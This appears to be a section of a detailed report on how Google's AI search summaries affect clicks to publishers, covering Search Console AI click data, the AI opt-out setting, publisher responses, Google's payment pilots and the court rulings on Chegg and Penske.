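### What happened when websites could leave

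A natural experiment on Google's claim about publisher controls began on 31 August 2026, when every website became able to leave Google's AI features through a setting. According to Google, the setting doesn't affect a site's place in ordinary search. Liu compared 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, and so had the clearest reason to leave, with 180,000 that blocked none. Because only a site's owner can see the setting, Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in archived American search results but disappeared from the AI summaries.

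Almost no sites withdrew from the summaries. A week after the change, summaries still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with full records. By mid-November, citation rates for sites that block Google's AI training had risen by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that block nothing, from a base of 43%. The method can detect a withdrawal. The search-marketing firm Zyppy, the only site known to have used the setting, appeared in six of ten relevant summaries before it withdrew and in none of seven while it was opted out. But Liu can't detect publishers that withdrew only a section of their site, and eleven weeks is a short time for a large company to make such a decision.

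The result suggests that most websites would rather have their links in the summaries than not, which helps Google's case, but it doesn't show that the summaries benefit them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites regained their clicks when the whole summary disappeared, and no single publisher can remove a summary by opting out. A publisher that stays in can at least compete for the one click in ten that comes back.

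## What Google's own click reports show

Until December 2026, publishers had no direct way to count the clicks that AI summaries sent them. Search Console mixed those clicks with all the others, and the separate AI report that Google introduced in June showed only impressions. Google added clicks to the report on 1 December and announced at the same time that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. That is probably true, but a site in that half can still be losing visits because of the summaries.

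### From merged totals to separate clicks

Google began including AI Mode in Search Console's totals in June 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025), but it gave site owners no way to separate those figures from the rest. Search Engine Land explained that appearances in AI Mode answers counted as impressions, so a site's overall click-through rate could fall that summer only because Google had added a new kind of impression that people seldom clicked.

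Many site owners wanted the separate figures. In September 2025, a false claim spread online that Google had added a filter for AI Overviews, and John Mueller, a search analyst at Google, had to deny it, according to PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports*.

Google released two reports on 3 June 2026, one for AI features in Search and one for those in Discover. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) said they would show how often a site's links appeared, by date, page and country. They did not show clicks, and at first only some sites got them. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, pointed out that the figures did not separate AI Overviews from AI Mode and seemed to begin on 18 May 2026. AI Overviews had by then been running in the United States for two years, so American sites cannot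 use the Search report to see data from before they launched.

Users in the United States and Switzerland had the report by 23 June, Search Engine Roundtable noted. On 31 August Google extended it to many more users, but it still didn't include click data. Mueller said it was "not yet every domain" and that Google showed the report only where there was enough data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. A publisher could now see how often its links had appeared in AI answers, but not how many visits they had brought.

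Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, reported on 2 November that Google still had nothing to announce, a month before a UK rule required it to give publishers there their click data. Abu-Fadel reported that Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the site Trusted Reviews, expected the figures shortly before Black Friday. The figures came four days after Black Friday.

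On 29 November, *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report* (Schwartz, 2026) cited an anonymous source who said the click data would arrive in the coming weeks. Schwartz guessed that Google would start with a few users bound to secrecy. Instead, Google began giving the data to sites worldwide two days later, although the rule covered only Britain. The data went back about three months.

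### What "half of sites" hides

In its announcement, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), Google reports that of the sites that get impressions in Search's AI features every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". The other half therefore see the same rate or a lower one.

Google's 50% figure counts every site equally, so a company that rents out storage containers counts as much as the BBC. If the click rate in AI features is higher for most small sites and lower for most large ones, half of sites can do better while the great majority of AI impressions go to sites that do worse.

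Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. The ten sites in that check had about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 clicks in total, a rate of 0.15%. But five of the ten had rates of 1% or more, and the highest was 4.74%. One site had 92.8% of the impressions but only 68.5% of the clicks, so its rate works out at about 0.11%, against 0.66% for the other nine together.

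Pooled figures also look worse for Google when compared with ordinary search. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) combined data from ten sites and found an AI click-through rate less than half the rate for web search. Ten sites are too few to contradict Google, and this result and Google's claim could both be true. Schwartz polled search specialists and found them divided, with somewhat more reporting a higher rate in the main report than in the AI one. That is roughly consistent with Google's 50% figure. Google must have the pooled rate for all sites and could settle the matter by publishing it.

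Schwartz's rate of 0.15% is low partly because several sites share each summary. The typical overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited eight sources. Pew's panel clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits, or about 0.13% per cited source. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summary links got about 26 clicks per 1,000 searches with a summary, or 0.33% per source. Schwartz's figure is within that range, so Google's own counts don't suggest that the outside studies greatly understated how often people click these links.

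Still, a 0.15% click rate is probably too low for the web as a whole. In the December announcement, Google repeated its claim that AI features send websites billions of clicks a week. At 0.15%, even two billion clicks would take 1.3 trillion impressions. Google handles very roughly 115 billion searches a week, so it would have to show an average of more than eleven AI links per search, including searches with no summary. Either Google's total is wrong or Schwartz's largest site has a lower click rate than most, which seems more likely. The new reports don't let outsiders check the weekly total, because each owner sees only data for their own sites.

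### Why small businesses and newspapers get opposite results

Consultants and marketing agencies analyzed their reports within days. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*, used the consultant's own data to explain what site owners could do with the figures. Mankle (2026), in *Google AI CTR Benchmarks [143-Site Study]*, compared industries and page types across a larger group of sites.

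The most favourable results for Google came from a small web agency. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) compared click-through rates for five clients between 5 September and 4 December 2026.

| Client | AI features | Search overall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Bin-cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
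| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The gap is wider than the table suggests because the overall figures include the AI clicks. The title service got 1,710 clicks from 60,500 AI impressions, about half of all its clicks from Google. Its ordinary results alone had a click rate of roughly 1%. But these were the clients with enough AI traffic to compare, so they may be the ones that AI answers suit best.

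A low overall click rate is also easy for AI links to exceed. A local cleaning company probably appears far down the page for many searches, where hardly anyone clicks, which lowers its overall rate. Searches for a newspaper by name give it a high overall rate that few links in a summary could match. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how people search for a site, and only partly on how well its AI links do.

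Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported a result that fits this explanation. Across whole sites, AI links had a lower click-through rate than regular results, but on the same pages they had a higher rate for every page type except homepages.

This apparent contradiction can easily arise when the two kinds of link lead to different mixtures of pages. For example, if a newspaper's homepage gets 10,000 ordinary impressions at a click rate of 30%, and its articles get 90,000 at 1%, its ordinary results average 3.9%. Its AI links lead only to articles and have a click rate of 1.5%. That is higher than the rate for ordinary results on articles, where the two compete, but much lower than the ordinary average for the whole site.

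Comparing by page is fairer to Google than comparing by site, but the searches still differ. An article may be a source in the summary for one question and the ninth ordinary result for another. The summaries may also be lowering the click rate on ordinary results.

### The first figures from publisher sites

*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) was among the first analyses to look at publishers. Google's claim did not hold for most of the websites in the analysis, though Wilson-Beales, who writes about publishing strategy, stressed that they were not a fair sample of the web. AI features supplied a noticeable minority of search clicks on the typical site, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site's overall rate.

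AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods Wilson-Beales compared, while click-through rates fell on most. Publishers therefore can't treat growing visibility as a sign of growing readership, though the summer's impressions-only report encouraged that reading. A lower click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer clicks, as Seer Interactive's counts for October 2025 showed.

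The gap was much wider in Discover. For most of the publisher sites, AI features there made up a large share of visibility but a much smaller share of clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests that the AI text may tell people enough that they don't open the story, or that Google may add it to stories that would have drawn few clicks anyway. The report can't show which explanation is right. For news publishers, the answer may matter more than anything in the Search report, because Discover had become their main source of Google referrals by 2025. Google's 50% figure covers only AI features in Search.

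Recent articles had a higher AI click-through rate than older ones on the two sites where Wilson-Beales checked this. They also had a higher click-through rate in the same sites' overall Search figures, so the AI result doesn't show that news is safe from summaries.

The publisher figures may also include clicks on Top Stories, the row of news headlines that Google has long shown in ordinary results and that also appears in some AI Overviews. Wilson-Beales found that Google doesn't specify in its help pages whether the AI report counts these clicks. If the report does, some of the apparent interest in an AI answer's sources is just people clicking news headlines as they did before.

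The effect could be large. Suppose a news site has 10,000 AI impressions and 200 clicks, a respectable rate of 2%. If 2,000 of the impressions were headlines in a Top Stories box and people clicked 8% of them, the headlines brought 160 of the clicks. The other 8,000 impressions, where the site appeared as a source for the summary, brought 40 clicks, a rate of 0.5%. Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers take ten stories with strong AI click rates, search for their topics while the stories are live and save screenshots of where the links appear. This would show a publisher whether it has reason to worry, though it wouldn't yield a corrected rate.

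No large publisher seems to have released its own figures in the first week, although the companies that threatened to leave Google could now show how much traffic its AI features send them. They may be reluctant because, while low figures would support their complaint, high ones would weaken their position in any negotiation over payment.

### A good click rate and fewer visits

Even complete figures from every publisher would leave out displaced clicks, which Search Console can't record.

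This example is invented, but its proportions are close to those in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A gardening site appears in 100,000 searches a month, and people click its link 4% of the time. Google then adds summaries to 40,000 of those searches, and 2,000 of the summaries link to the site.

| | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before summaries** | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4.0% |
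| Ordinary results, searches without a summary | 60,000 | 2,400 | 4.0% |
| Ordinary results, searches with a summary | 40,000 | 900 | 2.25% |
| Links in summaries | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% |
| **After summaries, total** | 102,000 | 3,370 | 3.3% |

The site's AI report shows a click-through rate of 3.5%, compared with 3.3% for Search overall, which puts the site in the half that Google mentioned. But the summaries reduced clicks on its ordinary results by 700 a month and added only 70, so the site lost 630 monthly visits, or 16%.

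The site's 3.5% click rate on AI links is lower than the 4% it used to get from Search. It is higher than the site's current overall rate only because the summaries have reduced that rate to 3.3%. As summaries take more clicks from ordinary results, AI links can more easily exceed the average, so Google's 50% figure could rise even as publishers lose more clicks.

The owner can't reconstruct the table from Search Console. Subtracting the AI figures from the totals gives 3,300 clicks on 100,000 ordinary impressions, but the AI report omits the 38,000 summaries that didn't link to the site. Without them, the owner can't compare ordinary results on searches with and without a summary. A fall from 4,000 visits to 3,370 could just as well come from a wet spring or a drop in rankings. In Discover, even the subtraction may be wrong because, according to Wilson-Beales, Google's help pages don't specify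 whether the main totals include the AI figures.

Google is adding two more kinds of data: an AI impression share, in bands of 20 percentage points, and query groups, which sort searches into topics. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described both as still on the way at launch. Google won't show individual searches, saying that many are unique and could compromise people's privacy (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The privacy concern is reasonable, since people type long and personal questions into AI Mode. But without that data, a publisher can't compare clicks from a single search before and after a summary appeared, as the Daily Mail did in 2025 with the film producer's name.

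A site can learn a little more by opting out for a while, as the site Southern described in November did. But the summaries still appear on the results page during such a test, so the test doesn't measure most of the traffic the site loses to them.

Google's announcement also said that nearly a third of clicks from AI features in Search go to sites the person hadn't visited from Search in the past year. This is the best support so far for its claim that AI features help publishers find new audiences, but Google gave no equivalent figure for ordinary results. If a third of ordinary clicks also go to such sites, AI features are no better at introducing people to them. Some of the visitors may also not be new, since the figure would include someone who reads a newspaper daily in its app but hadn't reached its site from Search in the past year.

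Outside researchers will find it hard to fill these gaps quickly. Wilson-Beales notes that Google has not yet made the AI figures available through the Search Console API, so publishers have to export them by hand. A study of several hundred news sites, on the scale of Chartbeat's, would need each site to export its figures and agree to share them.

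## How publishers replied and what they did

Publishers and their allies have answered Google mainly on lost clicks, where their evidence is strongest, and have mostly ignored its claims about total clicks and changing reader habits. By early December 2026, none of the companies that had threatened to block Google Search appeared to have done so, and hardly any site was known to have used the new setting that keeps its pages out of AI summaries. Google had begun to pay some publishers, but the sums were mostly secret.

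### Answers to Google's claims

Digital Content Next, the trade association behind the 2025 survey of 19 publishers, disputed the charge that Google's critics rely on isolated examples. Its editorial director, Michelle Manafy, wrote on 8 October 2026 that "the evidence has moved beyond anecdotes," according to *DCN InContext* (2026), a summary of the association's newsletter. She added that AI answers consistently reduce clicks to publishers and that AI referrals are far too few to replace the lost clicks.

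The second point is a reply to Nick Fox's claim that AI features generate billions of clicks a week. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment supports both points, at least for searches that show a summary, and is much better evidence than the association had in 2025. But Manafy's statement doesn't address Google's claims that total clicks are stable and that readers have moved to forums and video.

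Jim Lanzone, Yahoo's chief executive, disputed a different claim, Liz Reid's statement that Google's exchange of value with the web "remains strong". *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported his remarks at a New York conference on 21 October. Lanzone said that for the internet's first 27 or 28 years there was a "social contract" under which publishers let search engines crawl their sites and search engines sent readers back. He said AI answers were now breaking that contract and "you can't run a business that way".

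Lanzone cited traffic declines of 60% to 70% without naming the publishers or the period. Some small sites have probably lost that much, since Chartbeat found an average fall of 60% among its smallest clients, but publishers in general have lost far less, about 40%. Google's complaint about cherry-picked figures is fair here. Lanzone also has a commercial interest, because Yahoo launched its own AI search service, Scout, in January 2026 and promotes it as a way to send readers to the original sources.

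The News/Media Alliance, which represents American newspapers and magazines, had complained more harshly in May 2025, when Google launched AI Mode across the United States. Its chief executive, Danielle Coffey, said that Google "takes content by force and uses it with no return". "No return" is an exaggeration, because people do click links in AI Mode, though less often than in ordinary search. "By force" was closer to the truth at the time, because a publisher could keep its articles out of AI answers only by damaging its search listing. That claim has been harder to defend since August 2026, when Google gave every site a way to opt out.

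Helen Havlak of The Verge challenged the idea that the web is healthy. "The extinction-level event is already here," she said in July 2025, in a report carried by Michigan Public, and she said many small publishers had already closed. The report's example was The Planet D, a travel blog that lost 90% of its traffic after AI Overviews launched and then shut down. One blog can't show why others closed, and Google also changed its rankings in those years.

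Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, overstated the evidence in November 2026 by writing that Agarwal and Sen's experiment "dismantles the main defense Google has offered". The experiment seriously weakens two of Google's defences, that outside studies are faulty and that the remaining clicks are better ones. But it doesn't test whether total clicks are stable, which was the central claim of Reid's August 2025 post.

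The publishers' replies have generally been weakest on changes in reader habits. In its submission to the British regulator, the Daily Mail's owner compared searches with and without an AI summary. Most others have pointed only to falling search traffic, which could also have fallen because readers moved to video.

### Publishers that want to keep Google

Some publishers still think Google is worth keeping. The Economist has ruled out leaving for now, and Reuters executives think the decision depends on how much a company relies on search. In *Google may buy publishers time*, Buttle (2026) made a broader case for staying, arguing that Google's AI products keep a "substantially degraded" version of the old exchange of content for traffic, while ChatGPT and its competitors return very little traffic. Buttle recommended that publishers use the years in which Google still sends them readers to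 become less dependent on it.

Buttle drew on a survey that the consultancy DJB Strategies and the pollster Ipsos ran for Britain's Association of Online Publishers. When they showed people AI Mode answers to the kinds of search that matter most to British publishers, 37% said they would click at least one news or media link. The figure was 26% for ChatGPT and 41% for a Google results page without a summary.

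These are statements of intention, and people's behaviour has been quite different. In the survey, AI Mode does only a tenth worse than ordinary search, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who had to use AI Mode made 44% fewer clicks per search than people whose summaries were hidden. The survey probably also understates Google's advantage over ChatGPT. In figures Liu cites, Google queries lead to another website almost six times as often as ChatGPT sessions do, although the Google figure covers ordinary search as well as AI Mode.

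Buttle's argument is therefore sound even if the survey is a poor guide to clicks. But it doesn't help Google much in the dispute, because Google can send publishers more readers than ChatGPT does and still send far fewer than it used to.

### Leaving the summaries but staying in search

The new Search Console setting is Google's best answer to the complaint that publishers have no real choice. Under the heading "Search generative AI", owners can include their site in Google's AI features or exclude it. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Excluding a site removes its links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and stops Google from using its pages to support the answers.

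Google began to honour the setting on 17 June 2026 for the sites that had it. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) explains that a change takes a few days to process and that the content should disappear a day or two later. The setting applies to a whole Search Console property, which is a site or a separately registered section of one, so a newspaper can't easily exclude a single expensive investigation. The setting also doesn't stop Google from training models on the site's articles, which publishers still control through Google-Extended.

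When Google announced the test, it wrote that sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions" from the AI features. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that, when the test began, publishers had no way to tell how much traffic they would lose by opting out. Since 1 December, they have been able to use their AI click counts as a rough upper limit on that loss.

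News publishers that opt out may also lose links in Top Stories. John Shehata of NewzDash looked at results pages with a Top Stories row and found the row inside an AI Overview on 15.5% of the American pages and 17.46% of the British ones. The row never appeared both inside the overview and in its usual place on the same page. Shehata expects sites that opt out to disappear from the rows inside overviews, which would leave them with no Top Stories link on those pages.

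A hypothetical newspaper that gets half of its search clicks from Top Stories would risk about 8% of its search traffic by opting out, assuming the Top Stories rows inside AI overviews bring as many clicks as the others. Google hadn't confirmed Shehata's reading when Search Engine Journal reported it, and NewzDash hadn't published its sample sizes or dates. But a news site that could lose a lot of traffic has good reason to wait for a test before opting out.

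Search Engine Land pointed out that a site gains little by opting out of the summaries alone, because Google can still write them without it. The invented gardening site whose monthly clicks fell from 4,000 to 3,370 could drop to 3,300 if it opted out alone. Its clicks would return to 4,000 if so many gardening sites opted out that Google could no longer write the summaries. Every site would gain if they all opted out, but each has a reason to stay in while the others do.

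Only a very large group would have that effect, since even USA Today, the most cited news site in the audit by Xu and colleagues, supplied just 2.8% of the citations.

Spencer Cohen of the University of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London made a similar objection in a law journal in spring 2026, before the setting existed. Davies, who was a software engineer at Google until 2022, wrote in a summary of their paper that an opt-out would be "ineffective" because it wouldn't protect publishers' business models or give them meaningful control over how Google uses their work. Rahul Jain predicted that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped them, because it would take them away from where people are looking. He runs Noble, a company that sells help with appearing in AI answers and would lose business if sites opted out.

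Others wanted publishers to try the control anyway. At a Press Gazette conference in London on 30 June, publishing executives heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used it (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). The panel included Josh Muncke of The Economist and Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail, and neither company is known to have opted out since. The sponsor was Prorata, an AI company whose co-founder Eugene Huang was on the panel and called the British rules behind the control "pretty historic".

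The only sites known to have used it are Zyppy and the site in Southern's November article, which may be the same site. No large news publisher appears to have announced leaving. Some may have left quietly, but Liu's data make it very unlikely that many did.

### What became of the July threats

In October 2026, USA Today and other newspapers owned by USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026). There is no sign that USA Today Co. has blocked Google. Its chief executive, Mike Reed, was not necessarily bluffing, because the six-to-twelve-month period that Adweek reported in July runs from January to July 2027.

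Pachal (2026) reported in late October, in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, that tens of thousands of bots try to copy People Inc.'s pages every day and that the company lets in only 38, according to its chief innovation officer, Jonathan Roberts. Google's search crawler is almost certainly one of the 38, because Google still supplied 21% of the company's traffic in August and a sudden loss of that traffic would have been easy to notice. The company has therefore carried out its threat against nearly everyone except Google.

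Reddit had less reason to act in public because it was negotiating a new contract. There is no sign that it has withdrawn its posts from Google's AI products. The July report that it might do so could have been part of the bargaining.

Publishers' position has also weakened since the summer. Some hoped that payments from other AI companies would replace income from Google, but Pachal reports that the big licensing deals seem to be dwindling. One publishing executive told a Digiday event in London that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who keeps a database of how newsrooms use AI, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Without other buyers, publishers will find it harder to walk away from Google.

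### Why studies of blocked crawlers don't settle it

Publishers considering a block sometimes look to research on sites that already block AI crawlers. In a December 2025 working paper, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimated that large news publishers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of visits by real people after blocking, compared with publishers that didn't block. Another estimate of the traffic loss is about 7%.

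The crawlers in these studies belong to AI companies such as OpenAI, or collect material for training models. A publisher can block all of them and still appear in Google's search results and AI summaries, because Googlebot fetches the pages for both. The 23% and 7% figures therefore don't measure what would happen to a publisher that blocked Google.

The 23% drop is also hard to attribute to blocking. Chatbots send publishers less than 1% of their page views, so losing all those visits would account for less than one of the 23 percentage points. Part of the remaining drop may be lost visits from the bots themselves, if they counted as traffic before the block. That would help explain why the loss of real visitors was smaller. The publishers that chose to block may also have already been heading for a steeper decline than the others.

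A publisher can better estimate how much traffic it would lose by leaving Google from its own records. People Inc. could immediately lose at most about 21% of its traffic, and somewhat less if loyal readers typed in the address instead. A site that gets half of its readers from Google could lose half. The nearest precedent, Axel Springer's milder attempt in 2014, lasted two weeks.

### The coalition against unpaid AI use

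On 12 October 2026, The New York Times, The Economist and the news agency Agence France-Presse joined a coalition of publishers that wants to stop AI companies from using or profiting from publishers' content without permission, according to Reuters' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). The coalition is called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR).

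About 40 members joined that day, bringing the total to more than 80 in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) lists newcomers as different as The Atlantic, the consumer-advice site Money Saving Expert and Blog Preston, an independent local news site in northern England. Blog Preston would struggle to get a meeting with Google on its own, so it has the most to gain from common terms.

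SPUR wants its members to agree on standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). One such standard, the Content Telemetry Standard, sets out how AI companies should report to publishers when their systems use or cite an article. Publishers could then bill AI companies based on use.

The coalition only partly answers Google. It deals with payment and permission, not with whether total clicks are stable or outside studies are flawed. The telemetry standard would show publishers how often an AI system used their work, but not how many readers stopped coming. It also depends on AI companies' cooperation, especially Google's. When a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, the publisher can at least see the request on its server. Google can write a summary from a copy already in its search index, without sending the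 publisher a new request.

### Google's offers of money

Google has responded to complaints about payment as well as clicks. In its June 2026 policy paper on AI governance, it mentioned new "value-exchange models". Brooker quotes its description of pilots with websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI responses.

That wording covers only grounding, which means looking up web pages to support an answer when somebody asks a question. In the same paper, Google defended training AI models on public web pages as legal and offered website owners a way to refuse through robots.txt. It was therefore willing to discuss payment for articles that help answer a user's question, but made no such offer for the millions of articles used to train its models.

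The larger of Google's two programmes that pay publishers is its News AI pilot, which includes about 400 publishers. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged in October 2026 that it pays participants for the delivery and use of their content to develop new AI features. The payment is for that service, so a publisher can receive it and still get nothing for the clicks it has lost to AI Overviews.

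The other programme, the "AI contribution pilot", addresses the complaint more directly. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays participating publishers when it judges that their content has contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. A new panel in Search Console shows each publisher its monthly earnings but not how Google calculates them, and one source called it "quite black box". The programme has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, and it extends well beyond news.

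Google was paying roughly 100 digital publishers in this way, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One earned more than $1 million over a year and another received about $50,000 to $60,000, according to The Information's figures, repeated in Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that participants also found the payments hard to predict and track from month to month.

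Whether such sums are fair depends on how many visits the publisher lost. The Wikipedia study's estimates imply that 1,000 visits are worth between $9 and $31 in advertising. At those rates, $50,000 to $60,000 would make up for 1.6 million to 6.7 million lost visits, which might be generous for a small site but trivial for a large one. The cost to Google is modest. If all 100 publishers earned $1 million a year, Google would pay $100 million, less than twice what it reportedly pays Reddit alone.

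Payment by contribution also leaves out much of what makes an archive useful. Pachal cites research by the firm AirOps that found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. The other 85% may have given the system background on the subject or helped it rule out a mistake, and a page that is no use for one question may be essential for another. Google may use a larger share of what it retrieves, but publishers can't check, because Google alone decides what counts as a significant contribution.

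Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked like "a legal fig leaf". An executive cited in *Should Publishers Block Google’s AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) warned that a publisher that takes the money could weaken its position in later talks, because Google could say it had already paid. That is a real risk if the sums are small. But paying some publishers extra also makes it harder for Google to maintain that traffic is enough, after years of telling publishers that traffic was the main thing they got for their content.

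Tobitt's July article cites a New York Post report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If the report is right, a publisher that uses Google's "clear controls" to opt out keeps its search ranking but gives up its chance of being paid. Such a condition would be reasonable for the contribution pilot, since Google can't pay a site for contributing to answers the site has opted out of. It is harder to justify for a news pilot that pays for other features.

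## What courts and regulators made of the claims

Publishers also took their complaint to judges and competition regulators. They lost in the United States, where Judge Amit Mehta refused to order an opt-out for them in September 2025 and in 2026 dismissed three lawsuits over Google's use of their content. In Britain, the competition regulator made Google give publishers more control and data.

None of the American decisions found that AI summaries did publishers no harm. A court decides whether a company broke the law, and a company can do a lot of harm lawfully. For example, a judge could dismiss a bakery's lawsuit against a supermarket that opened next door, even if the supermarket had taken half the bakery's customers.

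### No publisher testified

Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in general search. The Justice Department and a group of states had sued over the contracts that make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, so AI summaries came up only when Mehta considered remedies. Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) reported in *Judge rules Google must share some search data* that he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data, but let it keep its Chrome browser.

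The government had also asked that publishers be able to keep their content out of Google's AI products, but Mehta declined. In the passage Radsch quotes, he did not doubt that publishers faced new challenges from generative AI, but he said he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

Some of the best evidence did not exist at the time of the hearing in spring 2025, which came before Pew published its study and long before Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment. Publishers already had their own traffic records, but none of them testified. Axios' *Publishers shift AI ire to Google* reported that companies dependent on Google's traffic had been reluctant to challenge it, which may explain why. The government also chose its own witnesses, so the publishers' absence wasn't entirely their fault.

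Within two weeks of the decision, executives publicly disputed Google's account. At a conference in New York, Jim Bankoff of Vox Media said his company's analytics showed that visitors from Google were fewer, less engaged and quicker to leave. Mike Reed of Gannett, now called USA Today Co., said it was "100% false" that AI Overviews weren't getting in the way of traffic to publishers. Bankoff gave no figures, but he was describing the kind of evidence that Mehta had lacked. Vox Media then owned The Verge, so Bankoff's remark and Helen Havlak's similar one that summer were probably based on some of the same records.

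The remedies Mehta did order could help publishers indirectly, because a publisher would lose less by leaving Google if rival search engines gained users. AdExchanger expected little change, because Google's most closely examined contracts, such as the one with Apple, already let people pick another search engine.

Both sides have appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Appeal courts normally rely on the trial evidence, so the court is unlikely to give much weight to the later research on clicks.

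### What Chegg and Penske said they had lost

Chegg, which sells homework help and rents out textbooks, sued Google in February 2025. It alleged that AI summaries had "crushed" its traffic and revenue, according to MediaPost's *Chegg Sues Google, Alleges AI Overviews Destroyed Its Website Traffic*.

Chegg was a poor test of that claim. Fortune (2025) noted that a little under two years earlier, well before AI Overviews launched, Chegg's chief executive had called himself a "poster child" for companies whose stock AI was hurting. A student who can ask ChatGPT for the answer has less reason to visit Chegg, whatever Google puts on its results page. Google's summaries may still have added to Chegg's losses, but Chegg's lawyers would have struggled to separate the two causes at trial.

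Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, sued in September 2025, ten days after the remedies decision. Outlook Business reported its allegation that AI Overviews had coincided with "significant declines in clicks from Google searches", and that these declines had reduced its income from advertising, subscriptions and affiliate links. "Coincided" does not mean that AI Overviews caused the declines, and the objections to other year-on-year comparisons apply here too. Penske said it could avoid the summaries only by leaving Google search, which would be "devastating".

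Columbia Journalism Review called the lawsuit innovative because Penske relied on antitrust law rather than copyright. Two copyright cases against AI companies had gone badly for authors that June. But an antitrust claim required Penske to show that Google had unlawfully damaged competition, and proof of lost readers wouldn't be enough.

Penske's most interesting evidence on traffic came from Google. Its February 2026 brief said Google had acknowledged that giving "direct answers" on the results page "reduce[s] search referral traffic" and hurts publishers' ability to make money, PPC Land reported. This seems to conflict with Google's public claim that outside reports of large losses are wrong. But an opponent chose these fragments, and "direct answers" can also include Google's older answer boxes, not just AI summaries. The quotes support the general point that answering questions on the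 results page reduces traffic to publishers, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show how large the effect is.

### Why an expectation was not an agreement

The main claim in both lawsuits was reciprocal dealing, in which a company uses its power to make someone trade with it in both directions. For example, a railway might buy a steelmaker's rails only if the steelmaker ships all its goods by that railway. Penske Media (2026) argued that Google had forced a similar exchange on publishers, who supplied content in return for search traffic.

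Google replied in November 2025 that neither company had alleged the agreement that a reciprocal dealing claim requires, according to Whitford (2025) in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*. Google said it had never "promised to deliver" any search traffic, a phrase that Penske's brief quoted and Search Engine Journal reprinted. It also argued that it has no duty to index publishers' pages on the terms they prefer. LexisNexis' *Google defends AI search summaries in Rolling Stone publisher’s lawsuit* quotes Google calling Penske's case "legally defective in every way".

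Mehta agreed with Google and dismissed both lawsuits on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The companies had shown only that they expected traffic in return for making their pages available, and "an expectation is not an agreement". This was "simply how a general search engine works". The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google* reported that Mehta also rejected Penske's argument that the long history between publishers and Google implied an agreement.

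The companies' second claim was tying, which means refusing to supply one product unless the customer also takes another. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) explains why that failed too. Google doesn't promise any publisher a particular amount of traffic, so Mehta found that it couldn't make traffic conditional on anything. Penske also argued that Google tied AI Overviews to Search, but Mehta saw the two as one integrated product.

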